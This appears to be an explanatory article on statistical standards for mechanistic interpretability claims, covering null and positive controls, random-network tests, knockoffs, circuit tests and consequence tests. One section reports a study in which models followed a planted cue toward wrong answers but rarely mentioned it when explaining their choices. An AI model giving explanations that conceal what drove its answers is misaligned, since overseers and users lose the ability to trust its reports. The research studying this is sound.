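# Standards for accepting mechanistic interpretability claims beyond null controls

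## Mechanistic claims and the tests used to accept them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training process, but that process sets the network's parameters, often billions of them, without indicating what each one does. Anyone who wants to know how a language model adds two numbers therefore has to work out the method from the finished network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking whether the hypotheses are correct. The second step produces a mechanistic claim, a statement about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. The third needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough to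 accept the claim.

The choice of criterion has practical consequences. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. On that definition, a false claim accepted under a lenient criterion will mislead people who use it for these purposes.

### Activations, features and circuits

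A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these lists. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are its activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), individual units of the network, called neurons, often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. This makes the network harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one thing.

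Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that is proposed to represent one concept. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list, and the larger the weighted sum, the more active the feature. Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect related behaviour. In everyday use, the word also covers candidates that nobody has yet tested for any causal effect.

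Researchers use two tools to look for features by observation, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations alone. An SAE needs no labels. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector x as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are learned directions and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one token. The SAE has many more directions than the vector has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, whose activation vectors hold 2,304 numbers. The researcher or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

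A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. The best-known small example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. One component writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. A later component, called an induction head, matches the final B to that information and copies C from that position into the prediction.

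Other tools intervene on the network while it runs. Ablation removes or neutralises a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs, copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, and measures the resulting change in output.

### One feature, three claims

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a middle layer of a language model, finds a feature that activates most strongly on "Monday", "Thursday", "Saturday" and similar words, and labels it "weekdays". The researcher could then make any of three claims about the feature in a paper, each stronger than the last.

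The weakest claim is that the feature fires on weekday words. The researcher supports it by counting words. Weekday names might make up one word in 500 of ordinary text but one in five of the words on which the feature is active. The count establishes an association but doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the signal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network merely represents from information that its later computations use, and they cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task never required. The weekday signal could likewise be represented but unused.

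A stronger claim is that removing the feature harms weekday predictions. To test this, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting weekday names, and by more than it does for other words. If so, something downstream depends on the feature, but the test doesn't establish what the feature contributes. For example, the feature might raise the probability of all seven day names by the same amount whenever a day name is likely to come next. Removing it would then hurt every weekday prediction without changing how the model ranks Tuesday against Wednesday.

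The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the feature to compute dates. This claim has implications that the ablation above did not test. In a prompt such as "three days after Tuesday comes", removing the feature should change which day the model gives the highest probability, and the effect should be larger than in a stock phrase like "Shrove Tuesday", which needs no calculation. Putting the original activation back should restore the right answer. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, then derive what should change, where, and what should not.

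All three sentences can be shortened to "we found a weekday feature", and a reader who sees only the short version cannot tell which of the three the evidence supports.

### Criteria and controls

Adding a threshold to the counting rule could give an acceptance criterion for the weekday label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used such a rule for SAE features. A feature was accepted if the frequency of a given token coming next when the feature was active was more than four times that token's overall frequency. This is a descriptive test, meaning that it checks the property by which the candidate was found or defined. The researcher noticed the weekday feature because it fired around weekday words, and the test confirms that it does, preferably on fresh text.

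A consequence test checks a separate implication of the claim, usually by intervening on the model. The implication must be specified independently of how the candidate was found. Removing the weekday feature and measuring the damage to weekday predictions is a consequence test of the feature's label. It would be a weak test of the claim about computing dates, because a feature that promotes all seven weekday names equally would also pass. Whether a test counts as a consequence test therefore depends on the wording of the claim as well as the experimental procedure.

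Controls check whether either kind of test is faulty. A null control is a candidate built to lack the claimed structure, which a sound criterion should reject. For the weekday feature, the researcher could take a random direction in the same activation space, or scramble the feature's own weights so that it keeps its size but loses its orientation. If the counting rule accepts these too, it is too lenient. Null controls can't show that a criterion is too strict, because one that rejects everything passes them all. Detecting that error takes a positive control, a candidate known to have the claimed structure, which a sound criterion should accept. The researcher could use the model's gradients to calculate the direction that most raises the probability of "Tuesday", and remove it. If the ablation test still shows no particular harm to "Tuesday", then finding no harm after removing the weekday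 feature is only weak evidence against the claim.

### From a dead salmon to random networks

Null controls, unlike positive controls, have become the usual minimum, partly because of a series of embarrassing demonstrations. The most famous of these came from outside computing.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, which recorded a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. They showed the salmon 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels for a rise in signal during the photographs, using a conventional threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including several in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

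At a threshold of one in a thousand, a search through 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false positives by chance, and the usual smoothing of neighbouring voxels makes them appear in clusters. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel survived, even at a threshold relaxed to 0.25. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about such corrections. The study was persuasive because nobody had to argue about whether the salmon was really taking a human perspective, so the fault had to lie in the analysis.

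Probes have a different weakness, which correcting for multiple tests does not fix. They are trained, so they can learn a task themselves. If a probe predicts parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy, the network's activations may encode grammar in an accessible form, or the probe may have identified each word and learned the grammar itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a null control for this case by keeping the activations and replacing the labels. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. No network can have encoded this arbitrary assignment, so a probe can do well on it only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

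They tried this on the language model ELMo. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real part-of-speech tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes scored about the same on the real tags, but the control task shows that the second could have reached most of its score by memorising. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better on the random labels (93.0) than on the true ones (92.3). The control also made it unclear which of ELMo's first two layers represents parts of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

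*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines, but objects that the control task looks nothing like language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solver is "a pure memorizer". The objection is fair, because a low score on random tags shows only that a probe memorises badly. Concluding that the probe's success on real tags came from grammar in the activations requires a further assumption.

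Researchers have adapted the null control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish internal states from a model's written reasoning that recover the answer when patched into another run from those that don't. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at that position. The probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases reported for the layers in the main analysis, which they could not have done by detecting position alone.

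The broadest version of the null randomises the network itself. A network with random weights has not been trained, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects findings that feature attribution, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction (the matching of a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm) can all yield plausible explanations of random networks. It also includes a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and a fully randomised copy of the language model BERT. Several components of the activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the verdict with some success. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, as it did in the brain-scan study of a dead salmon. It is harder to deal with effects that are large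 compared with chance but no larger than those found in a random network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. A separate language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature would fire. In many settings, and particularly in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Both were well above the scores from a further control, which fed the trained network a fresh random vector for every token and scored close to chance.

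Those descriptions may still have been accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure already present in the text, and they found that its features tended to fire on one token or a handful. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in trained networks. A random network could therefore provide a feature much like the one in the invented example, which fires only on "Tuesday". "Fires on the word Tuesday" would accurately describe that feature, but it would be a mistake to present it as something the model had learned about the calendar.

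Korznikov and colleagues froze some parts of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at their random starting values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

After results like these, a mechanistic claim without a null control is hard to defend. If a method gives the same result whether or not the structure is there, that result is no evidence for the structure. Shuffling labels or randomising weights to check this also takes little effort. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a formal hypothesis test against randomised networks, yet calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar". Suppose the weekday feature clears that bar. It fires on weekday words far more often than random directions and scrambled copies do, and no feature from a randomised network comes close. This still leaves open what the researcher has shown about how the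 model handles weekdays.

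## What a null control shows, and how it can fail

### The random-network test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test that works for any interpretability method. The researcher picks a statistic, a single number measuring how well the explanation fits. For the weekday feature, this could be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the feature's activity separates the seven weekday names from all other words. The researcher then runs the whole method on the trained network, which here means training an SAE, searching its features for the best weekday candidate and scoring it. Suppose the candidate scores 0.90.

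Next, the researcher makes B copies of the network with the same architecture and fresh random weights, and repeats the whole method on each. The repetition has to include the search. Otherwise the best of thousands of features from the trained network would compete against one arbitrary feature from each copy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

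Suppose B is 20 and the best features from the random copies score between 0.35 and 0.62. None reaches the trained network's 0.90, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had scored 0.93, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the 21. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so it would come first one time in 21. The test is therefore valid even with few copies, although more copies allow a smaller p-value, with a minimum of about 0.0099 for 100 copies.

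Rejecting the null rules out only the hypothesis that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores this method gives to untrained networks of the same architecture. The researcher can conclude that training changed the network in a way that raises the score. Later layers might still ignore the feature, or the feature might respond to other calendar words that the test text lacked.

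*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes on BERT, using 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted whether a film review was favourable, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. When they predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity reveals much about its part of speech and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures only what training adds to this information.

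The hypothesis a null control tests depends on which part of the network is randomised. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomised only the weights of the later blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, which fell to about 38 per cent after the random blocks. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better, so the trained blocks must contribute something. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the trained model's advantage over the control could have come entirely from its embeddings.

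### Testing hundreds of features at once

The random-network test gives one result for one statistic. A researcher who finds hundreds of features that correlate with a concept also needs to know which of those correlations to trust. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature its own null control.

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled film reviews through Pythia-70M and recorded the activity of the 512 most active features of an SAE on one layer. Each feature then received a knockoff, an artificial column of numbers that relates to the other features as the original does but carries no further information about the labels. Formally, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the labels once the real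 features are known. Enkhbayar generated them as

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise,

where X holds the centred activations, Σ is their covariance matrix and S is a diagonal matrix that controls how far each knockoff departs from its original. The noise is Gaussian, with a covariance chosen so that the knockoffs vary together in the same way as the real features.

A classifier then predicted the labels from all 1,024 columns. Each feature's statistic W is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. A feature with nothing to add should beat its knockoff about as often as it loses, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W at or above t. The rule sets the threshold at the smallest t for which

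(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The target false discovery rate, q, is the average share of false selections that the researcher will tolerate. With q at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The rule implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so more than a tenth of these 129 could be false. It also requires the knockoffs to have the right distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated with a Gaussian. The approximation looks poor for sparse features. The feature with the third-highest W was zero on all but 5.2 per cent of reviews, whereas a knockoff with Gaussian noise is almost never exactly zero.

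The method limits false selections but not missed ones, and a feature can also fail because another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75 per cent of the features examined are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. For the 129 features that passed, the labels came from the reviews rather than the model's output, so the test measures what the features reveal about sentiment, not whether the model uses them.

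### Testing whole circuits

For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed a set of tests that later work still takes as its starting point. Three of them check ideal properties:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model. In their experiments, this meant beating the model on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs.
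- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's score on an input should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score on it.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes unless the data reject that hypothesis. This reverses the usual burden of proof. A small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the first two tests.

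They tried the tests on six published circuits. Two, from small transformers compiled from known programs, served as positive controls. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One continues repeated sequences (induction), one completes the documentation of Python functions (docstring), one works out who received an object in a sentence (indirect object), and one chooses a later year than the one given (greater-than).

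| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. One of them, the sufficiency test, checks whether the circuit is more faithful to the full model than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a chosen size. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which had failed every ideal test, beat random circuits even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the full model. Yet Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without making it less faithful, so a circuit that is far better than random can still contain many connections it doesn't need.

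The partial-necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. When Shi and colleagues replaced the missing activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that removal effects alone are not enough to judge a circuit.

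More recent work suggests that random circuits of equal size are easy to outperform. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), keeping only 79 selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) lowered the model's margin on one version of the task by 0.28. Keeping a random set of about the same size from the same layers lowered it by 0.65, almost as much as the 0.69 lost by keeping no heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 160 statistical tests of how circuits function. Only 38 were significant, including all six that involved random baselines.

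*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a null for circuit searches that repeats the entire selection procedure after exchanging labels within pairs of examples, for the same reason that the random-network test repeats the search for a feature. Rejecting this null doesn't show that the selected components are minimal or unique, or what they represent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates that stay valid when a researcher scans many candidates and checks the results as they come in. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling to certify that a circuit remains faithful across defined ranges of inputs and patched activations. Its procedure with the strongest guarantee of a small circuit was also the slowest.

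### Nulls that are too hard to beat

All of these tests depend on a null that is neither too easy nor too hard to beat. For a claim about a feature direction, a uniformly random direction is usually too easy to beat, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Many researchers therefore use a covariance-matched null, drawing random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the model's activations so that the null directions resemble those the model uses.

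*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a research programme on refusal and moral judgement that relied on this null. The researchers built a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from differences in average activations on datasets of moral content. To test whether another direction was moral, they measured how much of its length lay inside the subspace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

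On Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.92, so a direction had to lie almost entirely inside the subspace to count as more moral than a random one. One of the model's activation dimensions accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and nearly every direction drawn from the matched distribution pointed mainly along it. The moral directions also had a large component along that dimension, so they overlapped with the random directions regardless of what either represented. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest dimension accounted for 32 per cent of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.36. For the cosine between pairs of directions, which measures how closely they align, the 95th percentile of the null was 0.90 on Llama and 0.995 on Qwen.

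This failure, called saturation, is easy to miss because the test still returns an ordinary-looking number. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal axis of the activations, can detect it. The ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. It was 1.0 for Qwen and 43 for OLMo-3, a model with no dominant dimension. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation raised Qwen's ratio to 39 and restored the null control's ability to discriminate.

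Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is rescaling, but it can also flatten real structure. An alternative is to delete the dominant dimensions, but the two methods gave opposite results in one test of a refusal direction. After rescaling, the direction overlapped with the moral subspace more than the controls did (0.20 against 0.10), while after deletion it overlapped less than they did (0.21 against 0.45–0.55). In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at a different position or with a different prompt format, because no adjustment to the null will settle the question.

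The second failure occurred on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the token just before the model begins its reply. As a positive control, the programme took known moral directions and measured each one's overlap with a moral subspace built without it. The overlaps were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the covariance-matched null's 95th percentile of 0.557, so the known moral directions failed the test.

The largest single dimension here holds just 0.2 per cent of the variance, and rescaling lowers the null only to 0.52. The difficulty is that the activations at this token occupy few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space of that size, a random direction should have an overlap of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 with any three-dimensional subspace, which is as high as the positive control's score.

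If the refusal direction had scored 0.30 at this token, a researcher without the positive control might have reported that refusal has nothing to do with morality. The positive control shows that a low score at this position is uninformative. Reblitz-Richardson recommends arranging the results as a ladder: a floor, the matched null, the measurement itself, and the range of the positive control. If the positive control's range lies below the null, the measurement cannot show that a direction is absent. A low participation ratio is a warning sign of this problem but doesn't prove it. GPT-OSS-20B also has a narrow space at the corresponding token, yet its positive control scored 0.53, above the null of 0.48.

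All of this evidence comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. But the arithmetic behind both failures is general, and Llama and Qwen are among the models researchers study most.

### Nulls that are too easy to beat

A matched null can also be too lenient. Eftekharizadeh (2026) found a clear case in *What Would Falsify It?*, which studies whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on whatever caused that answer.

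To plant a known cause, the experiment added a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. On three models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, the models rarely mentioned the expert (0.4 per cent of cases on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B). The transcripts can't show whether the computation behind an explanation used the cue when the explanation didn't mention it.

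Eftekharizadeh examined the model's internals by holding the answer fixed and comparing prompts that differed only in which wrong option the expert had named. The study gathered three kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as showing a model uses a variable. Each had a null control that removed the identity of the cued option but kept the procedure otherwise as similar as possible.

| Evidence that looks favourable | Matched null | Result |
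|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, short of the required 2.0 |
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes its output | Activations from a run in which the cue named another option | The two changes were almost equal, 0.194 and 0.189 |
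| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a covariance-matched random direction | On Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61–76 per cent of the effect |

The first two methods failed during development, so the main test used the third. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before opening the test data. The cue direction had to have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the null had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The null's effect also had to differ from zero by no more than a tenth of the effect of changing the cue itself.

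Llama-3.2-3B produced the most persuasive result, which many papers would have reported without further tests. The fitted direction explained held-out activation differences between cues with an R² of 0.95. Erasing the activations' component along this direction moved the model's next-token predictions towards those it would have made under the other cue. The shift was only 0.28 per cent as large as the one from changing the cue itself, but it was distinguishable from zero and exceeded the effect of a covariance-matched random direction in all three repetitions.

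The scrambled-label null was much harder to beat. Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options in each training example and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This direction could not encode which option the cue had named, but could still pick up anything else the prompts and the fitting procedure had in common. It reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect, well over the permitted half. The covariance-matched direction had not revealed this because it matched only the general shape of the activations and was not produced by the fitting procedure, so it could not reproduce that procedure's side effects.

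The comparison is imperfect because scrambling also changed which options appeared together in the training pairs, so the two directions differed in more than the meaning of their labels. The edits were at least similar in size, with the scrambled direction typically removing 0.83 to 1.04 times as much from the activations as the cue direction did. Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, the failure means only that this test did not establish that the model uses the cue.

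The other two models failed for different reasons. On Qwen3-1.7B, the cue direction had no detectable effect, so a null had no effect to reproduce. On Qwen3-8B, one of the two interventions had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh later ran a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules, and it passed on one of the two interventions. Erasing the cue direction had no clear effect. The other intervention, interchange, sets the component along that direction to the value it would have had under the other cue. This shifted the predictions by 0.047 per cent of the full cue effect and met all the criteria against both nulls in all three repetitions.

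A separate check of edit sizes weakened the result. All the directions had the same length, but the size of an interchange edit depends on how much the activations differ along the direction. Edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched one. The larger edits could have produced the larger effect whatever the direction represented. For erasure, the edits were similar in size and the effect was absent.

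The model might also have been responding to the expert's disagreement with the answer. The answer stayed fixed, so changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with it. Neither null could have revealed such a response. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass alongside both alternative explanations and left the criterion unchanged.

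## Testing the consequences of a claim

Null controls check what an acceptance criterion rejects, but not whether the candidates it accepts do what the researcher claims. The counting rule for the weekday feature could reject every random direction and every scrambled copy and still accept features that make no difference to the model's predictions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes measuring how often this happens. The researcher pairs the descriptive test with an independent consequence test, specifies that second test before scoring it, runs it on data not used to find the candidates, and reports three rates.

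### Three acceptance rates

Let G(c) be 1 if the descriptive test accepts candidate c and 0 if it doesn't, and let H(c) be the same for the consequence test. V is a suite of null candidates and P a suite of positive ones. Then

NAR = (1/|V|) Σ G(c), summed over the nulls in V

PAR = (1/|P|) Σ G(c), summed over the positives in P

CAR = Pr[H(c) = 1 | G(c) = 1, c ∉ V].

The null acceptance rate (NAR) should be close to 0 and the positive acceptance rate (PAR) close to 1. The consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share of accepted non-null candidates that also pass the consequence test. Suppose the counting rule accepts 1 of 20 nulls, 9 of 10 artificial features built to fire before weekday names, and 60 of an SAE's own features. Of those 60, 27 pass an ablation test. The NAR is then 0.05, the PAR is 0.90 and the CAR is 0.45.

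A low CAR may mean that the descriptive test is accepting candidates that lack the claimed effect, or that the consequence test is missing effects that exist. The consequence test therefore needs its own positive controls.

The NAR is an average over a chosen list of nulls, so adding easy nulls lowers it without improving the criterion. The paper's remedy is a typed suite, which labels each null by what it keeps from a genuine candidate and what it destroys. A degenerate null keeps nothing, and a randomised null keeps only the number of dimensions. A correspondence-breaking null keeps the statistics of both sides of a comparison but breaks the pairing between them. A task-confounded null keeps the geometry of a trained model but loses the meaning of the input. A structure-preserving null keeps the property that the test measures, and a sub-threshold null has an effect that is statistically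 significant but small relative to the noise. A single pooled rate would hide the specific weakness of a criterion that rejects random directions but accepts structure-preserving nulls.

A long list of nulls can still consist mostly of variations on one idea, so the researchers report the effective number of types, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of nulls that belong to type i. For example, a suite of five nulls, with two of one type and one each of three others, has 3.79 effective types out of a possible 4.

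They also recommend another null control, which they have not tried, for systems that revise a claim after it fails. This control is a version of the claim so weak that it is trivially true, such as "fires on some words" for the weekday feature.

### Maps between two networks

The first language-model experiment concerns a linear map W, fitted to predict model B's activations from model A's on the same text. The claim is that W connects corresponding information in the two models. The experiment used four pairings of layers from Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers fitted each map on half of 240 text sequences and scored it on the other half.

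The descriptive test accepted a map if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. One was R², the share of the variation in B's activations that the map predicts. The other was linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per token and every column centred on zero, *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula as

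CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. W appears nowhere in it, so CKA gives the same score to every map that anyone might propose between these two sets of activations.

Comparing the mapped activations with Y using CKA would not expose a rotated map either. CKA depends on the activations only through the table of similarities between tokens, XXᵀ. As *Geometric Stability* (2026) shows, rotating the activations by a matrix Q leaves this table unchanged, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. This invariance is useful for CKA's ordinary purpose of comparing networks, since two networks trained from different starting points need not share the same axes, but it makes the score unsuitable for testing a claim about one particular map.

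To test the consequences of the claim, the researchers took the difference between model A's activations on two texts and added it to A's activations at one position. They then passed the same difference through the map W and added the result to model B's activations. Both models' next-token predictions shifted. If W connects corresponding information, an edit that makes a token more likely in A should, once mapped, make that token more likely in B. The researchers ran 480 such edits for each pairing and accepted W if the median correlation between the two models' shifts was above 0.2.

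The table gives medians over the four pairings, with the number of pairings in which each test accepted the map.

| Map | Type of null | R² | CKA | Descriptive test | Correlation of shifts | Intervention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | – | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Genuine map, randomly rotated | Correspondence-breaking | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 | 0 of 4 |
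| Fitted on shuffled pairs | Correspondence-breaking | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted to random data with matching covariance | Randomised | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | Task-confounded | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted to an untrained network | Degenerate | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |

An R² of −0.96 means that the rotated map's squared error was almost twice that of always predicting the average activation. The map still passed the descriptive test in three pairings because its CKA was 0.61. Overall, the descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20 nulls, and the intervention test accepted none.

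Nearly all of the descriptive test's errors occur because it accepts a map on either score. CKA alone accepts 12 of the 20 nulls, and more data would not help because its formula does not include the map. R² alone accepts only 2. R² from fresh text would have been enough to reject the rotated map without an intervention. The map fitted on disjoint text is a better argument for intervening, because it had a median R² of 0.65 but transferred no effects.

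The results were similar for three pairings of ESM-2 models, which process protein sequences. The descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 nulls, and the intervention test rejected all 15. Both tests accepted the genuine maps and the two positive controls, which were a map from a layer to itself and a map between adjacent layers of one model.

An earlier version of the intervention test was faulty because it overwrote the activations at every position with a single averaged vector, which pushed both models towards the same frequent tokens regardless of the map. A control made of random tokens then scored 0.70, against 0.39 for the genuine pair. The researchers first corrected for this by subtracting the average response across edits. They later switched to editing one position, which prevented most of the shared response. The test also needs two models with the same output vocabulary, so the researchers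 could not compute a score when they used a chemistry model as a null.

### From enrichment to ablation

In the map experiment, the descriptive test failed against nulls. The same paper also examines, in an experiment on SAE features, what happens when a descriptive test rejects every null.

The researchers trained four SAEs, two on Pythia-160M (layers 4 and 8) and two on Pythia-410M (layers 8 and 16). They used 60 per cent of 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text to train the SAEs, 20 per cent to assign each feature a concept, and 20 per cent for the consequence test. A feature's concept was the next token most enriched when the feature was active. The descriptive test was the fourfold counting rule.

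Early attempts at this scoring selected the wrong features. Ranking features by how often they fired selected ones whose top token was "the", and ranking them by enrichment selected features for very rare tokens. If a token occurs k times in N positions, and a feature fires m times, including on every occurrence of the token, its enrichment is (k/m) / (k/N) = N/m. The k cancels, so a token that appears three times can score as highly as one that appears three hundred times. The researchers therefore required each concept to occur at least 60 times.

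Each SAE had four nulls: a random direction, the most enriched feature with its coordinates scrambled, the same feature with added noise, and a feature that almost never fired. All 16 nulls failed the test, so the NAR was 0. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the features used to build the scrambled and noisy nulls scored between 137 and 187.

This test was easy to pass. Enrichment cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of positions where a candidate is active, so a candidate active half the time can score at most 2. Three of the four nulls had no activation threshold, so they counted as active wherever the activations had any positive component along their direction. That alone may explain their low scores. In a first run, which defined a feature's concept as the token it fired on, one noisy copy reached an enrichment of 69 and passed.

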